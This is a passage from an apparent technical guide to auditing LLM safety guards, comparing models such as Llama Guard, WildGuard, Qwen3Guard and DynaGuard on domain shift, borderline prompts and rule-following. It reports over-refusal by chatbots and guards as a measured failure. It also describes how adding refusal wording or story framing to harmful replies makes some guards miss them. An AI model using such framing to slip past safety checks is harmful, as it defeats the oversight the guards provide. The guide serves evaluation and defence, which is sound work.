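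| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 36.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 44.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 22.7 | 51.9 |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Llama Guard 2 seems to be the best choice for law, but its F1 there is only 62.2%. Given its recall of 86.6% and equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, that F1 implies it also flagged about nine in ten of the safe legal texts. It apparently flagged texts for their subject, without distinguishing compliance from violation.

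Llama Guard 3 1B has a recall near 50% everywhere, and its F1 scores imply a precision near 50% as well. Random guessing on a balanced set would do about the same, and its F1 of 0.5 would beat both the model's average of 0.485 and the larger version's 0.423. Kang and colleagues argue from the gap between the two models that a smaller guard can be the better one. An auditor who saw such figures should first check the template and the output parsing.

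Low recall in a new domain can mean that the guard interprets the language poorly, or that its maker never intended it to flag that kind of violation. The results by category suggest that the second explanation matters a great deal. On rules for Instagram, the average F1 of all 19 guards was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 with the first Llama Guard to 0.692 with the fourth. For hate speech, it fell from 0.777 with the third to 0.734 with the fourth.

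The auditor can find out which explanation applies by choosing a harm that the guard already covers, such as fraud, and writing matched requests in everyday and professional language. If the guard catches only the everyday versions, the language is the problem. If it misses both, retuning it for financial vocabulary probably won't help. The form of the text matters too. In code generation and cybersecurity, most of the guards that Kang and colleagues compared did better on whole conversations than on single statements or requests, by more than 5 points of F1 on average.

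### Changes of style

Text on a familiar subject can also be unfamiliar in style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the new style almost never changed the correct verdict. The table shows four guards' error rates in per cent.

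| Guard | Misses, original | Misses, list | Misses, news | Misses, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

Formatting replies as lists made little difference, but three of the guards missed more harmful replies in story form. These guards also flagged fewer safe stories, so the style seems to have lowered their scores in general. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, flagged more of the safe stories.

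With 50 harmful replies, each miss adds 2 percentage points to the miss rate. HarmBench's classifier went from 6 misses to 18. That increase is statistically significant in a paired test, regardless of which replies changed. WildGuard went from one miss to six, which could be chance. An auditor who wants to test several styles needs a few hundred harmful replies and should choose styles that the product produces. A health chatbot, for example, is much more likely to answer in lists than to tell stories.

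### Refusals as a sign of safety

Some unfamiliar replies expose shortcuts that a guard learned from how its developer collected the training data. Developers often collect safe replies to harmful prompts from a chatbot that refuses such requests, and harmful replies from a model without safety training. A guard trained on these replies may learn to label any reply with refusal wording as safe, whatever else it contains.

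Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found this imbalance in two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. They then added refusal wording to harmful replies, without removing anything harmful, and tested nine guards on the results. Some guards changed their verdict to harmless, most often those trained on the two imbalanced sets. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose makers have not disclosed their training data, were also affected. Smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

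Refusal wording affected two NVIDIA guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data much less. On WildGuardTest, it changed their verdicts hardly more often than neutral sentences did. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 generated safe replies that explain a danger or offer other help as well as refusing, so it covers many kinds of safe reply. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the guards also differ in other ways. Training the same model separately on each kind of data would be a fairer test.

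This shortcut was easier to remove than the ones Fomin studied. When Feng and colleagues switched off a few internal components in the other seven guards, the average share of harmful replies that the guards missed because of refusal wording fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and their ordinary performance hardly changed.

An auditor can look for the imbalance by asking the vendor how many refusals in the training data have each label. The auditor's own test set needs the same check, because a guard that relies on refusal wording will score well on any set in which every refusal is harmless. The test set should therefore include replies that contain a refusal but still break the policy, and safe replies that do not refuse.

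## Testing borderline requests

A guard that handles new wording and unfamiliar text can still fail on requests near the boundary of what the policy allows. The health chatbot will receive many of these requests, because people ask about overdoses, addictive drugs and self-harm for ordinary reasons. Borderline requests are still a small part of all traffic, so the auditor has to collect them on purpose.

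### Three kinds of borderline request

People use "borderline" for three different problems, and each needs its own kind of label and test.

| Problem | Example | Label | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless request contains alarming words | How to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) | Acceptable under almost any policy | Pair it with a similar request that breaks the policy |
| Acceptability depends on context | Which shoplifting methods are common | A separate label for each context | Keep the request and change the context |
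| Informed people disagree | A joke about a religion | The share of labellers who would flag it, and the operator's ruling | Report results separately by how far labellers agree |

The shoplifting question becomes acceptable if the user explains that they run a shop and want to know what to look out for. For the health chatbot, an auditor could place a question about the highest safe dose of a sedative in a hospital tool for nurses, in a public chatbot, and in a conversation where the user has just said they want to die. Labellers then judge the question in each context under the policy.

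The guard has to receive the same context as the labellers. A guard that reads only the latest prompt cannot tell these three cases apart, however well its developer trained it. The policy should also state whether to believe a user's stated purpose, since nobody can check who owns a shop.

### Matched pairs

The two requests in a matched pair differ by a small change that alters the correct verdict. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process and the other how to kill a person.

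The pair score is the share of pairs in which the guard gets both members right. If a guard flags 90% of the violating members and passes 80% of the acceptable ones, its pair score can be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how the errors overlap. The table gives percentages of all pairs.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same pair | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
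| Independent | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| In the same pair as often as possible | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If R is the recall and S is the share of acceptable members passed, the pair score is between R + S − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of R and S. A guard that flags everything classifies half of the requests correctly but has a pair score of zero. Tossing a coin for each request would give a pair score of 25%.

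The auditor should report all four outcomes, because the pair score alone can mislead. In the bottom row, the guard has the highest pair score but gets one pair in ten backwards. Such reversals should be rare, and more than a few suggest that someone has swapped the labels. Pairs with both members flagged are the clearest sign that the guard is reacting to the subject or to a single word.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training chatbots to refuse more precisely, uses held-out pairs with 1,539 prompts on each side. It reports one refusal rate for the prompts a chatbot should refuse and another for those it should answer. These rates show whether a chatbot refuses too much, but not how many pairs it got right.

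A pair of prompts is a poor test if a guard can classify both correctly from a single word. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the training data paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. The pair is sensible for training, but in a test a guard could classify both prompts correctly just by checking for "bomb". Pairs that differ in the user's purpose are harder to solve this way, and the word-count baseline can show whether a whole set has this problem.

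### How researchers built XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts written to find chatbots that refuse too readily. There are 25 prompts for each of ten types, which include words with two meanings, violence in video games, definitions, and private details of fictional characters. The team then made minimal edits to these prompts to produce 200 unsafe contrasts. Every safe prompt has its own contrast in six of the types. In the other four, which concern discrimination and privacy, each contrast matches two safe prompts, so an auditor who calculates pair scores should treat the contrast and its two safe prompts as one cluster.

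Overall rates on XSTest can hide a problem with one type of prompt. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts, but it refused 52% of those about fictional characters' private details. That type has only 25 prompts, which is too few for a precise rate. A guard that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 11% on prompts of that type, at 95% confidence.

*CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on guards that adapt to new policies, predicts that XSTest's labels will remain valid under other moderation policies, except for a small group of prompts that includes some privacy questions.

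*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process to get a much larger set. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, the team had it rewrite each one as five prompts that sound harmful but should be safe to answer. Three other models judged each rewritten prompt, and it stayed in the set if most of them considered it safe. If they rejected a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt could still be included if the judges found the answer safe.

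The dataset contains 80,000 acceptable prompts, including a hard subset of 1,319 that several leading chatbots had refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts is used to detect models that accept everything.

Choosing prompts because chatbots refused them can concentrate labelling errors in the hard subset, since chatbots are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts that were mislabelled as safe. In a comparison with expert labels, the three-model vote accepted 16% of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% would be harmful after it. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, which is more than the whole hard subset. But two experts who reviewed the hard subset flagged only 38 prompts (2.9%), so most of its labels seem sound.

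An operator may disagree with some of OR-Bench's labels. One prompt asks about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, and a health chatbot's policy might require a supportive reply or a referral instead of a plain answer. Like other public prompts, OR-Bench's need relabelling under the operator's policy. In preliminary tests, *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, judged OR-Bench's prompts to be generally lower in quality than WildGuardMix's.

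### Guard results on the two sets

Sadhu and colleagues ran several guards on acceptable prompts from both sets and on 1,000 ordinary requests from the public instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows the percentage each guard flagged. The general model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama that the team asked to judge whether each request was harmful.

| Guard | Ordinary requests | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset |
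|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.3 | 1.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1 | 5.6 | 56.8 |
| General model as judge | 2.5 | 17.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2 | 3.2 | 19.3 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

WildGuard flagged three of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and about 990 of the 1,319 in the hard subset. Even if the 38 disputed prompts were all real violations and WildGuard had flagged every one, it would still have flagged 74% of the others. A vendor could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 75% for the same guard.

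The false-positive rate in deployment depends on how much of the traffic is borderline. If a share h of acceptable messages resembles the hard subset and the rest resemble the ordinary requests, WildGuard's false-positive rate is 75.1% × h + 0.3% × (1 − h). This exceeds 1% once h is above 0.94%. A health chatbot could easily receive that share of borderline questions, so the claim needs a separate false-positive limit for them.

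A guard that rarely flags anything would score close to zero, so the low figures at the bottom of the table are not necessarily good results. Sadhu and colleagues explain all three of the lowest OR-Bench scores this way, but the explanation does not fit Llama Guard 3 8B, which flagged 19% of the prompts. An auditor can test the explanation by also running the guard on OR-Bench's 600 harmful prompts.

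Other papers report much lower rates on OR-Bench. In *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026), WildGuard flagged 8.6% of the prompts and Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 7.7%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 (2.2%). These tests probably drew on the full set of 80,000 prompts, most of which are easier for chatbots than the hard subset. An audit report that gives an OR-Bench score should state which prompts the audit used.

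The XSTest figures do not match either. *PGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 12.88% of prompts, compared with 5.6% in the table. The 12.88% cannot be a share of the 250 safe prompts, because that would be 32.2 prompts. The test must have used a different selection of prompts or a different way of averaging, and it also ran the guard in strict mode.

XSTest has become too easy to distinguish between the better guards. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% for its guard, Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports 4.0% and presents this as an improvement. The first rate amounts to twelve wrongly flagged prompts and the second to ten, and an exact paired test of that difference would give a p-value of at least 0.5.

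### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Most guards can only label a borderline request safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", which combines two of the problems above because it covers both context-dependent content and content that may be acceptable in some applications but not others.

The "controversial" label reflects disagreement between the Qwen Team's strict and lenient models, not between people. The team's account of how it trained these models is inconsistent. It reports that extra safe examples made a model more permissive in early experiments, but it also describes adding safe examples to train the strict model. Before treating the label as a sign that people would disagree, an auditor should have several people label a sample and check whether they disagree more on controversial items than on others.

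The table gives the full results of counting the label each way in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, with ranks among the 14 guards.

| Controversial counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | Rank by recall | Rank by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 61.33% | 10th | 1st |
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 75.63% | 1st | 11th |

The guard's output is identical in both rows, so Qwen3Guard's ranking means little unless we specify how the operator will treat controversial items.

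These figures also imply that the benchmark counts as unsafe about 89% of the texts that the guard labeled unsafe, 53% of those it labeled controversial and 26% of those it labeled safe. The three labels therefore put the texts in a sensible order. But the controversial label, which the guard gave to about 38% of the texts, barely changes the chance that a text counts as unsafe, which is 54.7% across the whole benchmark. The benchmark's own labels rely mostly on Perspective, and human labels might give different results.

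Neither loose nor strict mode is better on every benchmark. In the Qwen Team's own tests, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 82.8% on ToxicChat in loose mode and 69.5% in strict mode. On Aegis, strict mode did better, with 90.8% against 76.3%. In *YuFeng-XGuard*'s comparison across languages, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode.

The Qwen Team's headline average uses the better mode for each test set. For the 4-billion-parameter version on English prompts, this gives 89.3%, compared with 87.0% for PolyGuard, a rival guard. With one mode throughout, the average would be 85.6% (strict) or 86.2% (loose), both below PolyGuard's. The 8-billion-parameter version would also fall behind PolyGuard. An operator can run only one mode at a time on a given message, so the vendor should choose the mode using the development set and fix it before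 the test.

### When labellers disagree

Labellers may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the policy is unclear, or because they have different views of what is harmful. More careful labelling fixes the mistakes, and a clearer policy fixes the ambiguity. Adding more labellers does not remove differences in values.

Majority votes hide how much labellers disagree. If five labellers split 5–0 on one item and 3–2 on another, both items can get the same label. The label from the 3–2 split is also unstable. Suppose 60% of informed people would flag an item. A majority of five randomly chosen labellers would then flag it 68% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. A guard whose verdict differs from one panel's has not necessarily made an error.

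Who is on the panel also matters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) builds a separate model of each annotator, which predicts that person's safety labels from features of the text. On DICES, a set of human safety ratings, these models showed that demographic groups differed systematically in their safety priorities. Majority labels would have hidden some of these views. The models predicted labels from language models with more than 80% accuracy, but that figure may not apply to human annotators.

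Demographic groups are only a rough guide to individual opinions. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a labeller's own habits or moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do. But collecting people's values is expensive, so the paper still considers demographics a useful substitute. It also found that culture affected ratings in DIVE and PRISM, two general safety data sets that were not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

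For a compliance test, the auditor still needs one correct verdict per item, because the operator's software has to do something with each message. The person responsible for the policy can rule on disputed items before the test, and the pass rule can use those rulings. The auditor should also keep every labeller's vote and report the guard's error rates separately for unanimous and split items, because errors on unanimous items are much stronger evidence against the guard. If one group of users consistently objects to texts that the majority accepts, the operator may want to change the policy, even if the guard has applied it correctly.

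Leaving out disputed items makes a test easier. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven benchmarks into one test of content moderators. One of them, ToxiGen, has human toxicity scores from 1 to 5. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as acceptable, and dropped the items that scored 3. This gives cleaner labels, but the results don't show how moderators handle the texts in the middle.

### Grading severity

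Severity is a separate question from disagreement. Everyone may agree that a mild insult breaks a policy, while experts may disagree about whether a detailed chemistry question does, even though misclassifying the chemistry question could do far more harm. Some graded labels confuse the two. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a data set for guards that read images and text, has five safety levels based on the verdicts of three guards. All three must agree for the safe and unsafe ends, and the three levels between them indicate disagreement. A middle level therefore shows that a text was hard for the guards to classify, not that it is moderately harmful.

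Labellers can record severity by answering a second question about how much harm would follow if the chatbot complied. The auditor then calculates recall at each severity level. Suppose 40 of 400 violating prompts are severe and the guard misses 20 prompts in all. Its overall recall is 95%, but if all 20 misses are severe, it catches only half of the severe prompts. Each level needs enough prompts, because 40 are too few to show 95% recall even if the guard catches every one.

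### Weighing misses against over-blocking

Harsh and colleagues prioritize recall, so they count controversial texts as unsafe and accept the loss of precision. The right choice for an operator depends on how rare violations are and how harmful each kind of error is.

Hu weights and adds a classifier's errors as (1 − π)F + πλM, where π is the share of messages that are harmful, F is the false-positive rate, M is the share of harmful messages missed, and λ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. If Qwen3Guard had the same error rates in service as in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, strict mode would raise recall by 37 points and the false-positive rate by 39 points. On that assumption, the table shows how large λ would have to be for strict mode to have the lower total.

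| Share of harmful messages | Strict mode costs less if λ is above |
|---|---|
| 54.7%, as in the benchmark | 0.87 |
| 3.4% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 1,050 |

On the benchmark, strict mode is the better choice even if a miss and a false positive are equally bad. When violations are rare, it is better only if a miss is about a thousand times worse than a false positive. Strict mode would probably add fewer false positives on ordinary traffic, so a miss would not have to be as bad to justify using it. In *PGuard*, strict mode flagged 0.43% of Alpaca's instructions but 13% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of the WildChat prompts may have been flagged correctly.

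Hu's comparison shows why equal weights are unsuitable for rare harms. When both kinds of error count equally and at most 5% of messages are harmful, the best-ranked model is OLMo-2-7B, a general model that missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of acceptable ones. If 5% of messages are harmful, it would misclassify about 12% of all messages. Passing every message would misclassify only 5%, so on those assumptions the operator would do better with no moderator.

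A λ of 1,000 may be reasonable if a miss could lead to a death and a false alarm only delays an answer about sunburn. But if the guard blocks a parent whose child has swallowed tablets, the delay could cause serious harm. No single λ fits both cases, so the operator should set a stricter false-positive limit for urgent questions than for routine ones.

False positives also affect some users more than others. Two of the general models in Hu's test flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. People who write about their identity, illness or abuse are more likely to use words that a poor moderator treats as harmful. An overall false-positive rate can hide this difference, so the auditor should calculate the rate separately for each sensitive subject.

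Making a system stricter often makes it over-block. Across 32 chatbots, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a chatbot refused harmful prompts and how often it refused acceptable ones. The study covered chatbots rather than guards and does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it is a good reason to rerun the borderline set whenever a vendor reports higher recall.

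Operators can avoid some of the trade-off by sending uncertain messages to human reviewers, but only if the guard is less confident when it is wrong. When Hu removed the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. Reviewers are also too slow for the parent in the example. For such questions, the chatbot could give emergency advice and a poison-control number instead of refusing. The auditor should then test the whole product, because the guard's verdict alone no longer determines what the user receives.

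## Testing whether the guard applies the rule it is given

The tests described so far change the messages and keep the policy fixed. But operators also change their policies, and a policy-conditioned guard should then change its verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues give an example of a guard that does not, a failure they call rule blindness. A company has a rule to delete personal data within 90 days, and the guard correctly flags a case in which the company kept data for 400 days. But it still flags the case when an unrelated rule replaces the 90-day rule, or when there is no rule.

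To test whether a guard applies the rule it is given, the auditor has to keep the case the same and change the rule. Suppose the rule limits data retention to 90 days and the case involves data kept for 400. One guard might compare the two numbers, while another has only learned that 400 days is a long time to keep data. If the test set pairs each case with a single rule, both guards give the same verdicts, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

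### Removing the rule

Sadhu and colleagues first removed the rule from OmniCompliance, the set of regulatory cases on which they had compared guards. They used their own probe, which averages a model's activations separately over compliant and violating cases, then scores a new case by how far its activations lie along the direction from one average to the other. The table gives AUROC averaged over 20 areas of regulation, with a word-count baseline.

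| Text supplied | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Substituting a rule from a different area of regulation also left the probe's AUROC at 0.955. Removing the rule did not significantly lower its AUROC in any of the 20 areas.

The evidence that the detector ignores the rule is weaker than it seems, because the team rebuilt the probe after each change. A detector that uses rules when it has them might do just as well if retrained without them. The result mainly shows that the labels can be predicted from the cases alone, which is also why the word counter improved without the rule.

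A finished guard cannot adapt in this way, so it makes a better test. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested finished models on a modified version of DynaBench, a set of 543 handcrafted conversations with custom rules that Hoover and colleagues made for DynaGuard. They removed only the rules that a conversation broke, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

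When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, all three models labelled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard's labels therefore depend on whether it has any rules, but much less on which rules it has.

They conclude that DynaGuard's training eroded its ability to reason about policies. The comparison does not establish this, because DynaGuard-8B was made from a larger model than Qwen3-4B, and they did not test that larger model. The 64% may also come from only a few dozen cases, because only unsafe verdicts can change to safe, and Qwen3-4B probably missed most violations, given its F1 of 26.9% on this set. Some of the verdicts that stayed unsafe could be right, because DynaBench policies have 13.8 rules on average and up to 91, and a conversation may break one that the labellers overlooked.

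As with rewording, the auditor needs a placebo, a change that leaves the meaning of the rules intact, and reordering the rules works well. Reordering lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% on another set of cases with written rules.

### Replacing the rule with one that permits the conduct

If no rule covers the conduct, a guard may fall back on its maker's ideas of harm, and an operator might not object, so the correct verdict is uncertain. A rule that explicitly permits the conduct removes that uncertainty.

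Sadhu and colleagues ran this test on Latent Policy Guard (LPG), the policy-conditioned guard that Li and colleagues developed. They gave it 200 violating cases, each with the rule it broke and four unrelated rules. LPG flagged 182. The table shows how often it changed those verdicts to safe when the rules changed.

| Change to the list of rules | Correct verdict | Changed to safe |
|---|---|---|
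| Remove all the rules | Safe | 44.5% |
| Remove only the broken rule | Safe | 44.5% |
| Replace the broken rule with a permissive one | Safe | 7.1% |
| Add more unrelated rules | Unsafe | 2.7% |

Reordering the list, which served as the placebo, changed 7.5% of verdicts, and replacing the rule with its opposite had no more effect than that. Removing the rule changed 44.5% of LPG's verdicts, although it should have changed all of them, so Sadhu and colleagues' summary that removing the rule leaves accuracy unchanged for every guard they tested is too strong.

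LPG seems to flag a case when the list contains a rule on the same subject, whatever that rule says. In at least 68 of the 182 cases, removing the rule changed the verdict, but replacing it with a permissive rule did not. LPG also cites a rule as broken, and it cited the right one 91% to 95% of the time. Matching the subject was enough to do this, because the other rules came from different areas of regulation.

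LPG's training may have encouraged this behaviour. Li and colleagues rewrote the harm categories of several public data sets as prohibitions, and whenever an example was a violation, they included the rule it broke. The training data may therefore have contained few rules that permit something.

A permissive swap can also be too easy. In an earlier set of 208 pairs, Sadhu and colleagues changed only the rule within each pair. The strict rule always made the case a violation and the permissive rule never did, so a detector could get every pair right by recognising strict wording, without reading the case. A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for such pairs reached an AUROC of 0.943. When the team removed this shortcut, the best probe on the same model reached only 0.616.

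### Crossing two rules with two cases

They removed it by pairing each of two rules with each of two cases. Suppose rule A requires a company to delete customer records within 90 days and employee records within 730 days, and rule B swaps the two limits.

| | Customer records kept 400 days | Employee records kept 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: customers 90 days, employees 730 | Violation | Acceptable |
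| Rule B: customers 730 days, employees 90 | Acceptable | Violation |

Each rule appears once with each label, and so does each case, so neither alone predicts the label. A detector whose score is r + c, where r depends only on the rule and c only on the case, does no better. If it scores the customer case above the employee case, it does so under both rules, which is correct under rule A and wrong under rule B. Similarly, if it scores one rule above the other, it does so for both cases, which is correct for only one of them. Half of the comparisons between a violating item and an acceptable one are therefore correct, so the detector's AUROC within the group is 0.5.

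Sadhu and colleagues made 200 groups of this kind, 25 in each of eight areas of regulation. In every group, the number in the case lies between the rule's two limits, so a program can compute the labels. The main measure is the share of groups in which all four verdicts are right. Tossing a coin would get 6.25% of groups right, and a rule-blind guard would get none because it gives a case the same verdict under both rules.

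| Detector | AUROC | Groups entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| The team's probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on the crossed items | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0–0.5% |
| LPG | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, answering at once | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

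Most of the fast detectors scored closer to 0%, the score of a guard whose output doesn't depend on the rule, than to the 6.25% expected from random guessing. Retraining a probe on the crossed items helped a little. Only the judge that reasoned step by step got most groups right, which shows that a model can solve the test.

That result comes from one model, one prompt and one run on a sample of 40 groups. The percentage and its 95% interval, 58.9% to 85.4%, match 29 correct groups out of 39, so one group seems to be missing. Counting it as a failure lowers the score to 72.5%. The judge used much more computing time when it reasoned than when it answered at once, so the test doesn't show that reasoning is necessary. A judge that gets about a quarter of the groups wrong is also still a poor guard.

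Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were bound to score low because they use fixed taxonomies and never receive the rule. Their scores confirm that operators cannot enforce their own rules with these guards, but are not evidence about policy-conditioned guards. LPG was the only guard in the crossed test built to read a supplied policy, and Sadhu and colleagues leave open whether DynaGuard would pass.

Choosing the right label also requires comparing numbers. A guard might find the right limit in the rule and then fail to compare it correctly with 400, especially if it has to answer immediately. That mistake would be a failure of arithmetic rather than rule blindness.

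An auditor can avoid this problem with rules that do not involve numbers. For the health chatbot, rule A could allow questions about the highest safe dose of painkillers but not of sedatives, and rule B could do the opposite. The auditor tests each rule with the same two prompts, one asking for the highest safe dose of a painkiller and the other for that of a sedative. Rule B is deliberately odd, so a guard that relies on its training instead of the rule will probably get it wrong. Each group of four rule-prompt combinations counts as one test case when the auditor works out the sample size.

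### Compliance benchmarks that word counts can solve

Few public benchmarks could replace a purpose-built test like this. Sadhu and colleagues ran word-count baselines on seven compliance benchmarks and found that four of them cannot show whether a detector applies the rule it is given.

| Benchmark | Best word-count AUROC | Assessment by Sadhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | Solvable from words |
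| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | Solvable from words |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | Solvable from words |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | Solvable from words |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | Usable |
| IFEval | 0.574 | Usable |

The original cases in OmniCompliance state the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations. The team removed these statements before testing, but the rest of the text still revealed the labels. A direction in a model's activations that separates positive film reviews from negative ones also separated violations from the other cases with an AUROC of 0.914, evidently because the violations are described in more negative language.

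Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the style of its documents still predicts the labels. IFEval has the lowest word-count score, and its labels come from a program that checks whether a reply followed an instruction.

SafePyramid has a different fault. A guard could do well on it by learning which rules people usually break, without looking at what anyone said. The word counter uses only the rule, and words from the conversation alone give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. To find both faults, an auditor has to run the word counter on the rule alone and on the case alone.

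The DynaBench result needs careful interpretation because the word counter was trained on part of the test set and then classified the rest. When Sadhu and colleagues trained it on DynaBench's official training data instead, it did little better than chance on the test set. DynaGuard therefore probably did not learn the same word cues from its own training data.

Even so, a guard can do well on DynaBench without the policy, as LPG did in the earlier example of truncation. LPG's AUROC was 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case and 0.681 with the correct policy.

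### Guards trained to follow new policies

Several teams have trained guards to follow unseen policies. Their tests are harder than ordinary safety benchmarks, but none of the published scores rules out rule blindness.

In DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues kept the rules in the DynaBench test set separate from those in the training data. Some test policies explicitly permit content that usually looks harmful, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. Training on DynaBench's policies raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B on the test set from 26.7% to 75.4%, while training on ordinary safety data raised it only to 33.3%.

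Training on varied policies clearly helps, but the test does not show whether the guard applies them. The team wrote violating and complying conversations for each policy, so the chatbot's behaviour changes while the rule stays the same. A guard could therefore do well by recognising when a chatbot seems to have done something wrong. The removal test, in which DynaGuard-8B changed only 36% of its verdicts, suggests it partly works this way.

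In another, more encouraging experiment, the team used the instructions in IFEval as policies and had DynaGuard explain to a chatbot, Ministral-8B, which instruction its reply had broken. The chatbot then tried again, and its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guards did not help. Since word counts predict IFEval's labels poorly, DynaGuard probably read at least some of the instructions. But the other guards may have flagged fewer replies, which would have given the chatbot fewer second attempts. A fairer comparison would have the chatbot retry every reply that DynaGuard flagged, but without any explanation.

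*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) first compares guards with the general models they were built from. On a set of financial risks outside the guards' training policies, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.65, while the general model behind it had 0.81. Granite Guardian and both sizes of ShieldGemma also did worse than the models behind them.

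Their remedy is to change the policy during training. For some examples, they delete up to five harm categories at random. For others, a language model edits the policy so that a previously acceptable prompt becomes a violation. The table shows how a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did on the financial set after different kinds of training.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
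| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| With deleted categories | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With edited policies | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

When trained on edited policies alone, the guard flagged everything, probably because the edits only turned acceptable prompts into violations. Liu and colleagues did not make edits in the opposite direction because they considered them harder to automate reliably. When they deleted categories, they also kept at least one that a violating prompt still broke. The training data therefore had no examples of a policy change making a violation acceptable, which is what the permissive swap tests. The method also did not help every model. Gemma 2 2B had an F1 of 0.81 before any fine-tuning and 0.80 after the new training.

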